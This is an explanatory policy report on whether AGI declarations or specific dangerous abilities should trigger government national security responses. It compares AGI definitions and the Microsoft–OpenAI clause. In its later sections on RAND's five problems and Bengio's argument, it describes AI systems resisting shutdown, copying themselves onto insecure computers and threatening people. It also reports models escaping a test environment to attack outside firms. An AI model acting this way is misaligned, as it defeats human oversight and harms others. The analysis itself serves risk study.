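# AI capability thresholds and AGI declarations as triggers for national security responses

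## What a trigger is and what AGI means in policy

Governments plan for national security threats by deciding in advance which events call for a response, but they have only begun to do this for artificial intelligence (AI). Developers release stronger models every few months, and only a few of the improvements could matter a great deal for security. Much of the debate is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, and whether governments should wait for AGI before responding, act before it arrives, or disregard the idea.

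Jim Mitre heads work on global and emerging risks at RAND, a nonprofit policy research organisation. In his March 2025 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, he asked what the government would do if a leading AI company announced that its forthcoming model could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers. He thought such a model could badly upset the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace. In RAND's video of the testimony, he advised officials to think through such contingencies and have plans ready.

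Mitre offered the example as part of a warning about AGI, which he described as human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. But the million programmers in his example need to be good at only one kind of task, so a model could fit the example and pose a security problem without meeting his definition of AGI. The government in the example also knows only what a company has announced about an unreleased model.

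### Three definitions of AGI

The field has not agreed on a definition of AGI or a test for it. Three well-known proposals differ widely.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because this definition is based on paid work, an assessor would want evidence of whether the systems can do actual jobs with little supervision and better than the people who hold them now. The charter does not specify which work counts. If physical work does, systems could meet the definition much later.

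Meredith Ringel Morris (2023) and colleagues at Google DeepMind started from the idea of a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, then replaced the single finish line with a ladder called "Levels of AGI". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the rungs:

- Emerging: about the level of an unskilled human.
- Competent: the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks.
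- Expert: the 90th percentile.
- Virtuoso: the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than all humans.

Systems from about 2024 reached only "Emerging" on this scale. The DeepMind group grades narrow systems separately, so it rates AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, as "Virtuoso" narrow AI and not as AGI at any level. A program that could only break into computers would also count as narrow AI, even if it did so better than any human. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, one of the group's principles is to focus on potential instead of deployment, so a model can qualify for a level in the laboratory before anyone deploys it.

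*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides that standard into ten abilities drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. Each ability counts for a tenth of the score, and 100 percent signifies AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. GPT-5 received full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, since a system that scored 90 percent overall but zero for memory would have a kind of amnesia. They also acknowledge that other weightings would be reasonable and that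 different graders could reach different totals. The scores are from October 2025 and don't cover later models.

A system could meet one of the three definitions and fail another. For example, a model might be excellent at software, accounting and legal drafting but unable to form lasting memories. Its developer might compensate by feeding it the whole history of a project at the start of each session, a kind of workaround that Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". The model might then conceivably do most paid work better than people do, and so meet OpenAI's definition, while still scoring 90 percent or below on the psychological scale. Conversely, a system that scored 100 percent might fall short of both DeepMind's "Competent" rung and OpenAI's charter. A perfect score describes a very able generalist, who would not rank in the top half of tax lawyers or structural engineers,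 because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out specialised know-how of the sort that employers pay for.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that current systems already are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definition. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. DeepMind's ladder, the psychological battery and a measure of how efficiently a system learns new skills did not, and the economic definition was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing labour. The paper is a preprint by a single author who chose the definitions and did the scoring himself, and nobody else has repeated the exercise. The main result depends little on his scoring, though, because it is clear from the definitions themselves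 that they measure different things.

People who work on security have their own definitions of AGI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a roundtable of about 80 people at the US Capitol in September 2025. One speaker described AGI as millions of programmers limited only by computing power, another as a "deception machine" that keeps governments in a permanent fog of war, and another as a system able to "automate the process of automation". An official using the first definition would watch software output, one using the second would watch foreign propaganda, and one using the third would watch the inside of AI laboratories.

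Some of this may improve with better measurement. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), attributes policymakers' difficulty in designing effective governance to a lack of empirical grounding, and proposes a fuller taxonomy of human cognition as a remedy. Better tests would show where a model stands on a given scale, but officials would still have to choose the scale. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to have stopped expecting AGI to arrive on an identifiable date. In a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, he said he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time".

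### The four parts of a trigger

A trigger is a rule for acting that needs four parts: what to measure, the threshold, who decides that a system has crossed it, and the response. In a flood warning system, for example, an agency measures the height of a river, five metres is the danger level, a duty officer confirms that the river has reached it, and the town evacuates.

"Act when AGI arrives" supplies none of the four parts of a trigger. It does not specify whether to measure paid work, percentile ranks or psychological test scores. A government that chose one of these measures would still need to set a level, such as half or nine tenths of all paid work. It would also need to decide whose judgment counts, since the developer might announce AGI's arrival, a panel of scientists might certify it, or an intelligence agency might conclude it in secret. Nor does the phrase specify the response.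 Officials could secure the model against theft, restrict its sale, buy it for the armed forces, warn the operators of power grids or open talks with a rival state.

"Act when AI can hack" is better because it specifies an ability to measure (breaking into computer systems), but it still sets no threshold, and the possible thresholds vary widely. A low one would be a model that can find a simple flaw in a badly written program. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a much stronger "Cyberwarfare AI" that can design and execute multi-stage campaigns against energy grids, financial systems or defence networks. Mitre's worst case is stronger again, a first strike in cyberspace so complete that the victim cannot strike back. A government that agreed only to act on hacking could still argue for years about which of these it meant, who should decide that the threshold had been met and what to do next.

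All four parts can be written down even for AGI, as Microsoft and OpenAI did in their partnership contract. Until April 2026, the contract gave legal force to an AGI declaration, which is a public or contractual statement by a company, panel or government that AGI has been reached. Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) published, OpenAI would make the declaration and an independent expert panel would verify it. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology lasted until then. The contract had its own definition of AGI. According to a press report cited by Hendrycks and colleagues, the two companies had considered defining it as a system able to generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent.

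The companies did not rely on the definition alone. Simon Willison, a programmer who traced the history of the clause on his weblog, quotes a provision under which Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. The 2030 date was a fallback in case the panel never verified AGI. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged, and two months later they removed the clause, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. The clause had governed only commercial rights and bound no government. It also shows why the choice of decision-maker matters, since OpenAI stood to gain some freedom from Microsoft by declaring AGI, and the panel was there as a check on that.

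| Rule | What to measure | Threshold | Who decides | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Act when AGI arrives" | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| "Act when AI can hack" | Ability to break into computer systems | Open | Open | Open |
| Mitre's question to the Senate | Programming ability and the number of copies | A million programmers of top-1-percent skill | The company, by default | Open (this is what he was asking) |
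| Microsoft–OpenAI clause, October 2025 | AGI as the contract defined it | In the contract's definition | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Microsoft's exclusive rights end |

A trigger can also rest on a forecast. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. It suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition. The response is fairly clear, but the threshold is a probability that somebody at OpenAI would have to estimate.

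### The public bodies

Three public bodies come up repeatedly as possible choices to test AI models or decide whether a trigger has been met. The US National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, and it has its own AI security centre. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the US standards agency NIST, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of their models for demonstrable risks such as cyberattack, biological harm and chemical weapons. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release, and studies how well their safeguards work.

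The American centre began as the AI Safety Institute. The Secretary of Commerce re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to NIST. CAISI leads a testing taskforce that had the NSA among its founding members and drew on more than ten agencies by May 2026.

The newest name, CAISSI, reflects a change in official vocabulary that can mislead. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Researchers, however, use "superintelligence" to mean AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. In US government documents, "super intelligence" now covers everything that the statutory definition of AI already covered, so its use doesn't indicate that anyone has found that a threshold has been crossed. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026),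 a law firm's reading of the order, finds that it changes no statute and puts no duty on private companies. The order does require the president's science adviser to propose a legal definition of super intelligence by late November 2026. If Congress adopted a broader or narrower definition than the current one for AI, the reach of laws that rely on that term could change.

### Terms for abilities and models

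A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a model should trigger some action. The US government has a classified threshold for cyber abilities under Executive Order 14409. Because abilities are hard to measure, some people prefer a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the ability. The usual example is training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. A developer can estimate training compute before the model exists, but it may be a poor guide to what the finished model can do.

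Uplift is how much more a person or group can do with a model than with the tools they already had. A model that repeats a dangerous fact from a library textbook gives almost no uplift to someone who can borrow the book. Mitre is worried about uplift when he describes a "malicious mentor" that explains to a nonexpert the specific steps towards a weapon. He adds that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building one.

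A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model loses this status when better ones appear, but it remains just as able to do harm. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, are public. Anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter it, and it cannot be recalled. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. NIST's centre has since published an assessment of it, but the model can no longer be withheld, whatever the assessment finds.

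### The competing views

Most of the disagreement is about what to measure. Some argue that governments should act when a system gains a particular security-relevant ability, such as advanced hacking, help with biological weapons or a decisive military use, whether or not anyone calls it AGI. Others would track general capability, or automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Still others would rely on computing power or the size of the company, and some would respond to actual incidents.

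## The case for acting on security-relevant abilities instead of AGI

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, set out a full case for acting on particular abilities in *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, published in The Regulatory Review in May 2025. He wants governments to focus most of their regulatory effort on "capability leaps", which he defines without reference to AGI as abilities that let malicious actors do harm that was previously impossible or impractical. A model that let someone without much scientific training develop a biological weapon would qualify, but deepfakes don't, because he sees them as a more convincing form of familiar misinformation.

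Other writers focus on AGI's flaws as a guide. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, praises the White House for leaving the term out of its AI Action Plan. An April 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that AI has "no single threshold that confers decisive, let alone permanent advantage". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025), arguing that if a company declares that it has built AGI, by whatever definition, "it is not an actionable event".

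These writers don't all want the same policy. Frazier and the Cipher Brief essay propose controls on specific threats, but Narayanan and Kapoor mainly want governments to help AI spread safely through the economy, and a footnote sets military AI aside for later work. One can therefore reject AGI as a trigger without accepting dangerous abilities as the replacement. The full argument for that replacement needs four premises:

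1. Nobody can define AGI well enough to act on it.
2. AI abilities are uneven, so a dangerous one can arrive before a general one.
3. An AGI declaration serves the interests of whoever makes it.
4. Security agencies have mandates and tools for specific threats.

### Whether AGI is definite enough to act on

The usual complaint is that people define AGI differently. Narayanan and Kapoor think that agreeing on a definition would not help much, because every available kind has a serious flaw:

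- **Effects on the world.** OpenAI's charter definition, which is based on paid work, belongs here. A system that met it would certainly matter, but no laboratory can test for this, since the result depends on how far people let AI into their workplaces. Society won't let AI run large medical experiments on people by itself, for example, so AI can't do the whole job of a medical researcher however able it becomes. Officials would learn that AGI had arrived only after the economy had changed.
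- **Inner workings.** Some researchers want to know whether a system understands and plans as people do. They can't observe this directly, and developers keep building systems that pass substitutes such as the Turing test without the humanlike qualities that the tests were supposed to reveal.
- **Test scores.** These are easy to check, but developers can aim for the test and produce a system that passes it without being much use elsewhere.

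Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a real milestone because the explosion was unmistakable and the weapon immediately affected the war. They expect AGI to have neither property. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen said that if you know AGI when you see it, he had seen it, while other people saw a marginal improvement.

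A later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, set off a similar dispute in September 2026, this time over benchmark scores. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of environments that humans can solve completely. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5 percent. Six months later, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation published two different scores for Astra because it had tested the model with two harnesses, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 percent with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the information the model works with.

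OpenAI said Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". The foundation treats 62.7 percent as the like-for-like figure and said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. The Next Web ran the headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

If a government had promised to act when a model scored 90 percent on this benchmark, Astra would have both met and missed the threshold on the same day. Both scores are valid. The lower one gives a fairer comparison between developers, while the higher one better shows what the model can do with software built to suit it. The government would have had to choose a harness in advance. Even a near-perfect score did not lead the people who run the test to call the model AGI.

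Switching to tests of hacking or biology would not remove this difficulty, because a model's hacking score also depends on the tools testers give it. But everyone knows what a hacking score is supposed to predict. Officials can check it against real attempts to break into networks, which succeed or fail, while they have no comparable event for checking an AGI score.

Even a term that nobody can define may be useful for planning. CNAS itself published this counterargument, four months after its commentary against the term. *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that no one knows how to define AGI or whether it is possible, but still holds that policymakers should take precautions against the worst outcomes. *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025), by the law professors Martin and Kelly, argues that the plan makes the danger from AI worse. In a summary on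 his own site, Martin appeals to the precautionary principle, arguing that governments should take steps now because there is a non-trivial possibility that AGI could threaten humanity's existence, even though some people doubt that it is close.

*Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, criticizes the AI Action Plan for not seriously engaging with the problems of governing AGI or superintelligence. CNAS praised the same omission. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* suggests proceeding without settling the matter, by choosing policies that would work across a wide range of scenarios.

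This reply seems right about preparation. A government can hire testers, write emergency plans and pay for research today without detecting that any threshold has been crossed. But "AGI" is too vague a term for deciding when to restrict a model. The two CNAS commentaries are therefore compatible, since AGI can be worth planning for and still be a poor signal for when to act.

### Whether a dangerous ability can come first

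Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as jagged because it is superhuman in many ways but in others lacks a toddler's understanding of the world. They infer that AI will have transformative effects long before it matches humans in every respect. If this holds for security, a model could become dangerously good at hacking while still failing at ordinary office tasks, and a government that waited for AGI would respond too late.

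Frazier looks for such abilities in three fields. In biology, he fears AI could help small groups design pathogens that spread more easily or evade vaccines, which once required an advanced state programme. In cyberspace, he describes software that finds new flaws, spreads by itself and changes its methods as defenders respond. His military examples are weapons that select targets without human oversight and swarms that coordinate among themselves.

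Much of this describes what AI could do, and Frazier gives no test results, so his essay is more useful for identifying which abilities would matter than for judging whether AI had them by May 2025. He also points out that the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, have used drone swarms against ships. That is a good example of a small force threatening larger powers, but he doesn't show that AI, rather than cheap drones, made this possible.

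Astra offers more recent evidence. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed the model at the "Critical" cyber level of its safety framework. Two days later, the ARC Prize Foundation declined to call it AGI. OpenAI could therefore judge Astra's hacking ability while the question of AGI remained open. Astra is weaker evidence that dangerous abilities arrive before general ones, because it was also one of the most capable general-purpose models in the world. The same improvements may have produced both its general ability and its hacking skill, in which case a measure of general ability might also have given warning.

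Watching a short list of dangerous abilities is also risky, because the list might leave out the general ability to find and use tools. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of chess, which language models play at a mediocre level. They imagine a much-improved version of o3 that would download a chess engine and play at a superhuman level. A model that was poor at some dangerous task might likewise find a specialist tool and use it. Testers who examined the model without internet access could then rate it as harmless.

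Frazier's "leaps" can be reconciled with the Cipher Brief essay's claim that AI has no decisive threshold. If AI improves continuously, the leaps may look as arbitrary as AGI, but what an attacker can achieve may still jump when the underlying skill doesn't. For example, hacking skill could improve smoothly from model to model, and there would still be a first model able to get through a particular bank's defences.

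The essay's case rests largely on how long it takes to put AI to use. According to The Cipher Brief, armed forces need models they have certified, tested and built into their systems, and the US military can take over a year to certify a vendor and its model. The country that fields AI fastest may therefore gain more than the one that trains the best model. Narayanan and Kapoor add that technical knowledge spreads too quickly for one country to keep a lasting lead. They estimate that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones in 2025, and the Cipher Brief essay puts the gap at 2 to 3 months a year later. On this reasoning, an AGI declaration in one country would not give it dominance, and its rivals would have little reason to treat the announcement as an emergency.

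The argument that adoption will be slow applies better to armies and economies than to attackers. A criminal group doesn't need to certify its software, and one successful intrusion may be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. They are confident that people can keep AI under supervision by limiting its power, but when someone misuses a model, the attacker decides what it may do. The disabling first strike in cyberspace that Mitre describes would also be a decisive threshold if it is possible, and the Cipher Brief essay doesn't address it.

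The rapid spread of AI abilities eases only the worry that one country will dominate. If competitors can match a new ability within months, an ability to attack power grids will also spread to many actors within months. Governments therefore have reason to watch for the ability itself, and they will have little time to respond once they find it.

### Who gains from a declaration

Leaders of AI companies have promised AGI within a few years, and Narayanan and Kapoor think these leaders have enormous incentives to declare that some near-future system qualifies. A declaration could attract customers and talented staff, while a failure to deliver might burst a bubble if investors have valued the companies on that promise. CNAS likewise complains that the companies' messaging makes AGI seem imminent and brings them more users, data and revenue. Narayanan, Kapoor and CNAS are all reasoning from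 the companies' incentives and don't claim to have evidence of private motives.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on Lex Fridman's podcast, "I think we've achieved AGI." *The Bridge to AGI*, from a personal newsletter by pontifexaaman, reports that Huang was accepting Fridman's definition of AGI as a system that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Almost immediately, Huang added that many people use it for a couple of months before "it kind of dies away". A security agency that responded to the headline would have been relying on a definition the host had just proposed.

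The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave both companies a financial interest in how AGI was defined. In 2019, OpenAI said it would license some "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

Willison also quotes a December 2024 report by The Information on the $100 billion test. Under the companies' 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. This was a sensible way to protect the investors, because OpenAI could not end Microsoft's rights until it had technology that could earn enough to pay them in full. It was useless as a measure of danger, because a model that could disable a power grid but earned nothing would not have counted.

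Willison's history records no declaration by OpenAI and no ruling by the expert panel, so it doesn't show how the experts would have decided.

The agreement of 27 April 2026 between Microsoft and OpenAI uses fixed dates where earlier terms depended on AGI. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* announces the same agreement. Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause is dead, and The Verge reached the same conclusion. The inference is reasonable because payments that don't depend on progress can't depend on AGI. The companies said they wanted flexibility and certainty,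 and fixed dates offer more certainty than having a panel decide whether AGI exists.

Governments also have an interest in labels. Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), replaced "artificial intelligence" in official usage. A week earlier, President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. Hindustan Times' *'Accuracy in language'* reports that the order was also meant to allay industry leaders' concerns about the risks of unbridled AI development.

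The new name inherited the broad legal definition of AI. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* defines it roughly as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by humans. A program that predicts which borrowers will miss their payments could fit that description. Trump has also pressed people outside the government to use the new name. On 8 October, as Arnold & Porter note, he wrote that the White House considers anyone who keeps using the old term "THE ENEMY". On 28 November he said the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would soon make the new term mandatory.

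The renaming shows what could go wrong with a trigger that depends on a word, even though it was not a declaration of AGI. If a law had required action once the government acknowledged that superintelligence existed, the order might have triggered it on 29 September without any change in any model. Six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a ban on "superintelligence", which Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes as one type of AI. The order then applied the word to every AI system that federal agencies use. A bill can avoid this confusion by defining its terms, but its drafters would first have to settle on a definition.

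A self-interested declaration can still be true, however, and self-interest can also affect claims about hacking ability. A company can gain publicity by announcing that its model is a formidable hacker, and OpenAI itself placed Astra at the "Critical" cyber level. Companies have reason to declare AGI as long as doing so brings attention and no restrictions. If declaring AGI or a dangerous level of hacking ability brought government controls, they would have reason to deny reaching it. Distrust of declarations is therefore mainly a reason to have someone other than the developer decide whether a trigger has been met, whatever the trigger measures.

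The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the large AI companies, argues in *The AGI Mythology* that governments also benefit from talk of AGI, because it gives them an excuse to "sit on their hands" while existing systems affect people's lives. That may be true of some harms, but in cybersecurity, at least, the US government took some action in June 2026 without waiting for anyone to declare AGI.

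### Mandates and tools for specific threats

That action was Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on 2 June 2026. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says that the order directs agencies to prioritize defending national security systems, Department of War systems and the systems of civilian federal agencies. Officials already protect these networks, so they would know to step up that work if warned that a model had become much better at breaking into them, but not if told only that AGI had arrived.

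Frazier's longer list of measures includes close supervision of AI that can design biological material, compulsory security tests for systems that can operate autonomously, and limits built into the hardware for high-risk uses. His biodefence programme would identify engineered pathogens quickly and keep spare capacity for making vaccines. He would also give power grids and other essential services backup controls disconnected from outside networks. The Cipher Brief essay similarly recommends narrow controls and intelligence sharing with allies such as Japan and Australia.

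Several of these measures would be worthwhile even if nobody ever detected an AI system crossing a threshold. Vaccine capacity also helps against natural outbreaks, and disconnected backups help against human hackers. A government that relied on such measures would therefore lose less if it misjudged a threshold. However, Frazier is asking Congress to create or pay for most of them, which suggests that agencies have the mandates but lack many of the tools.

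He also argues that a focus on new threats would leave alone "boring AI", such as educational tutors and scheduling software, which he thinks existing laws on consumer protection and discrimination can handle. He points out that small companies, unlike large ones, often can't afford lawyers to deal with broad AI rules. This is a real advantage, but only if the trigger stays narrow. His proposed tests for all systems "capable of autonomous operation" could cover an agent that arranges meetings as well as one that attacks networks.

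"National security" can be interpreted just as broadly. Frazier tests the limits of his own approach with the example of privacy. AI can infer that people are depressed from their language or pregnant from their purchases, even if they have told nobody. He first calls this a genuine breach of a threshold, then allows that reasonable people might see it as a worse version of an old problem. He concludes that his framework should guide attention rather than classify cases rigidly. That is reasonable for setting priorities, but a trigger has to either apply or not apply in each case.

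The list of security concerns tends to grow. The Cipher Brief essay calls for a strategy that addresses mass displacement of workers and market concentration as well as malicious use and military escalation. In autumn 2026, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force will examine risks to financial services, agriculture and transport as well as biosecurity. After the president's September meeting with technology executives, Clayton described a consensus that American leadership in AI matters most, according to DNA India's *Trump renames AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. If leadership is the main security interest, officials could treat delaying a dangerous model as a threat to national security, as well as releasing it.

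Supporters of ability-based triggers can answer much of this by naming an act instead of a field. "A model that lets an untrained person take control of a regional power grid" leaves far less room for argument than "a model that threatens national security". But the more precisely a government describes the act, the more likely it is to miss a danger it did not think to describe.

Existing mandates have the same limitation, because legislators wrote them for threats they already knew. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that autonomous systems will bring distinct risks, and CNAS raises the possibility that a system smarter than humans could escape human control. Even Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems train more capable successors. They doubt it would lead to unlimited acceleration but accept that they could be wrong. They also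 point out that definitions of AGI don't capture recursive self-improvement, since a company might have AGI and be far from it, or be close to it without having AGI. Frazier's list of hacking, biological and military abilities doesn't include recursive self-improvement either.

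## The case for acting on general capability or automated AI research

Frazier could fix his list by adding AI research to hacking, biology and weapons. Some security specialists think a longer list would still miss the main danger, a single system that can plan, act and invent in many fields, including fields nobody thought to list. On this view, governments should watch for general capability itself, or for the ability to do AI research, which could produce the other abilities in quick succession.

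An OpenAI paper on international security supports this view with a historical argument that general-purpose technologies and long-run shifts in economic strength have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons did. The paper also argues that the boundary between specialised and general AI is blurring, because general systems are taking over specialised functions. If so, officials looking for a dangerous hacking program may soon be looking at the same product as those looking for a very capable assistant. OpenAI sells general-purpose models and benefits if people think they are important, though historians can check the claim about past technologies independently. The bigger weakness is that shifts in economic strength take decades, while officials need a trigger that marks a particular time to act.

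In an interview with RAND, Mitre contrasts narrow AI with generative AI and says he is most struck by how creative people are in finding new uses for generative AI. Any list of dangerous uses is likely to lag behind the new ones people find.

### RAND's five problems

In February 2025, Mitre and Joel Predd, a senior engineer at RAND, published a paper on five national security problems that AGI would pose. Mitre summarised them for the Senate the following month. The last column of the table is about a government whose only triggers are tests of whether an AI system can do dangerous hacking or help with biological weapons.

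| Problem | What Mitre fears | Would a cyber or biological threshold catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | One side suddenly gains a decisive weapon, such as a cyber strike that prevents retaliation | Partly |
| Systemic shifts | Wide adoption of AI changes which armed forces are strong | No |
| Empowered nonexperts | AI guides untrained people through making dangerous weapons | Yes |
| Artificial entities | An AI system acts on its own and resists human control | Partly |
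| Instability | Countries and companies race for AGI, and the race leads to conflict | No |

A cyber threshold suits Mitre's own example of a wonder weapon, the disabling first strike, because a model capable of it would presumably have passed any sensible hacking test long before. But he defines a wonder weapon by the advantage it gives, and that advantage could come from a field with no test. He proposes letting military operators experiment with the best models, with enough computing power and the right networks, to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon". By experimenting freely, they may find something that no examiner had thought to test.

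The systemic shifts are slower. AI might make it easier to find hidden forces or easier to hide them, favour a few precise weapons or a mass of cheap ones, and strengthen central command or weaken it. Like the Cipher Brief essay, Mitre treats adoption as more important than invention, drawing on the political scientist Michael Horowitz's history of military innovation. Neither a test of a single model nor a test for AGI would reveal such a change, because it would result from many purchases, exercises and reorganisations. Officials would have to study what armed forces are using.

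Thresholds for particular dangers work best against empowered nonexperts, since these thresholds are meant to measure uplift to untrained people. Even here, testers who only grade a model's advice could underestimate the uplift, because, as Mitre notes, AI agents may carry out some of the steps themselves.

An AI system would probably need to be good at hacking to escape from its developer's computers, and a cyber test could detect that skill in advance. But the test would not show whether the system was inclined to escape. A test of general capability would not show this either, because an obedient AGI and a disobedient one could earn the same score. Testers would have to examine how a model behaves as well as what it can do.

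Instability depends on what governments believe about each other. Mitre expects perceptions of AGI's feasibility to matter as much as the technology, and he compares the danger of miscalculation to the Cold War. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), part of a RAND series that Mitre co-edits, discusses the race at greater length. If Mitre is right about perceptions, even a false AGI declaration could cause a crisis if a rival believed it. Governments therefore have good reason to plan for such declarations, including those they consider unfounded. The plan would mostly concern the rival's reaction, and the model itself might not need to be restricted.

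Mitre told RAND that a sensible strategy should not "over-optimize" for any one of the five problems. A crash programme to build AGI, on the scale of the Manhattan Project, might secure an American lead but could spur China to race, increasing instability. A moratorium might prevent a rogue AI but let another country get ahead. An official who relied only on a test of AI hacking ability would make a similar mistake, by preparing for the problem that is easiest to measure.

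In RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd call the threshold to AGI "unknown, potentially unknowable" and expect increasingly advanced AI to transform economies and armed forces regardless of when companies cross it, so they are not asking governments to wait for AGI. Their work therefore supports preparing for general AI more strongly than it supports using AGI as a trigger. The same is true of RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, which simulate a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, where senior officials recommend a government response. Each exercise begins from a scenario written by its designers, while real officials would first have to work out what had happened.

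### Loss of control and strategic skill

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, gives the fullest argument that loss of control is a security problem. His paper, first published by the Aspen Strategy Group, a policy programme, proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Companies have strong commercial and military reasons to build AI that plans and acts by itself.
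2. A system with almost any long-term goal has a better chance of achieving it if it keeps running.
3. Such a system may therefore protect itself, even if nobody gave it that goal.
4. A sufficiently able one could copy itself onto insecure computers around the world, persuade or threaten people who might turn it off, and eventually manage without them.

A list of separate dangers looks weakest at the last step, which combines hacking, persuasion and long-term planning. A system could conceivably be below the danger level in each skill and still be dangerous when it uses all three together. Officials who tested each skill separately would get no warning of this.

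Bengio concedes that research obstacles might delay human-level AI by many years or even decades, but he relies on the precautionary principle to justify acting anyway. Part of his argument became less hypothetical in July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and attacked outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. But hacking was central to that incident, so it also supports using a well-designed cyber threshold.

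Bengio names three other threats: adversaries using AI, damage to democratic politics, and a first owner of superintelligence who becomes powerful enough to stop everyone else from building it. He warns that addressing one threat alone could be a "monumental mistake". For instance, racing to build AGI before an adversary could make the other threats worse. A trigger for general capability would at least prompt officials to consider all of these threats, but they couldn't use it to identify which one they were facing.

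*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay posted on an online forum, tries to say more precisely which general ability matters. It rejects both AGI and superintelligence as milestones and proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, meaning AI agents that are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. Chief executives, military officers and statesmen are its human examples. The skills include:

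- predicting how the world, and especially people, will behave;
- persuading, manipulating and delegating to people, and building coalitions;
- making plans and gathering resources over years, and adjusting when things change.

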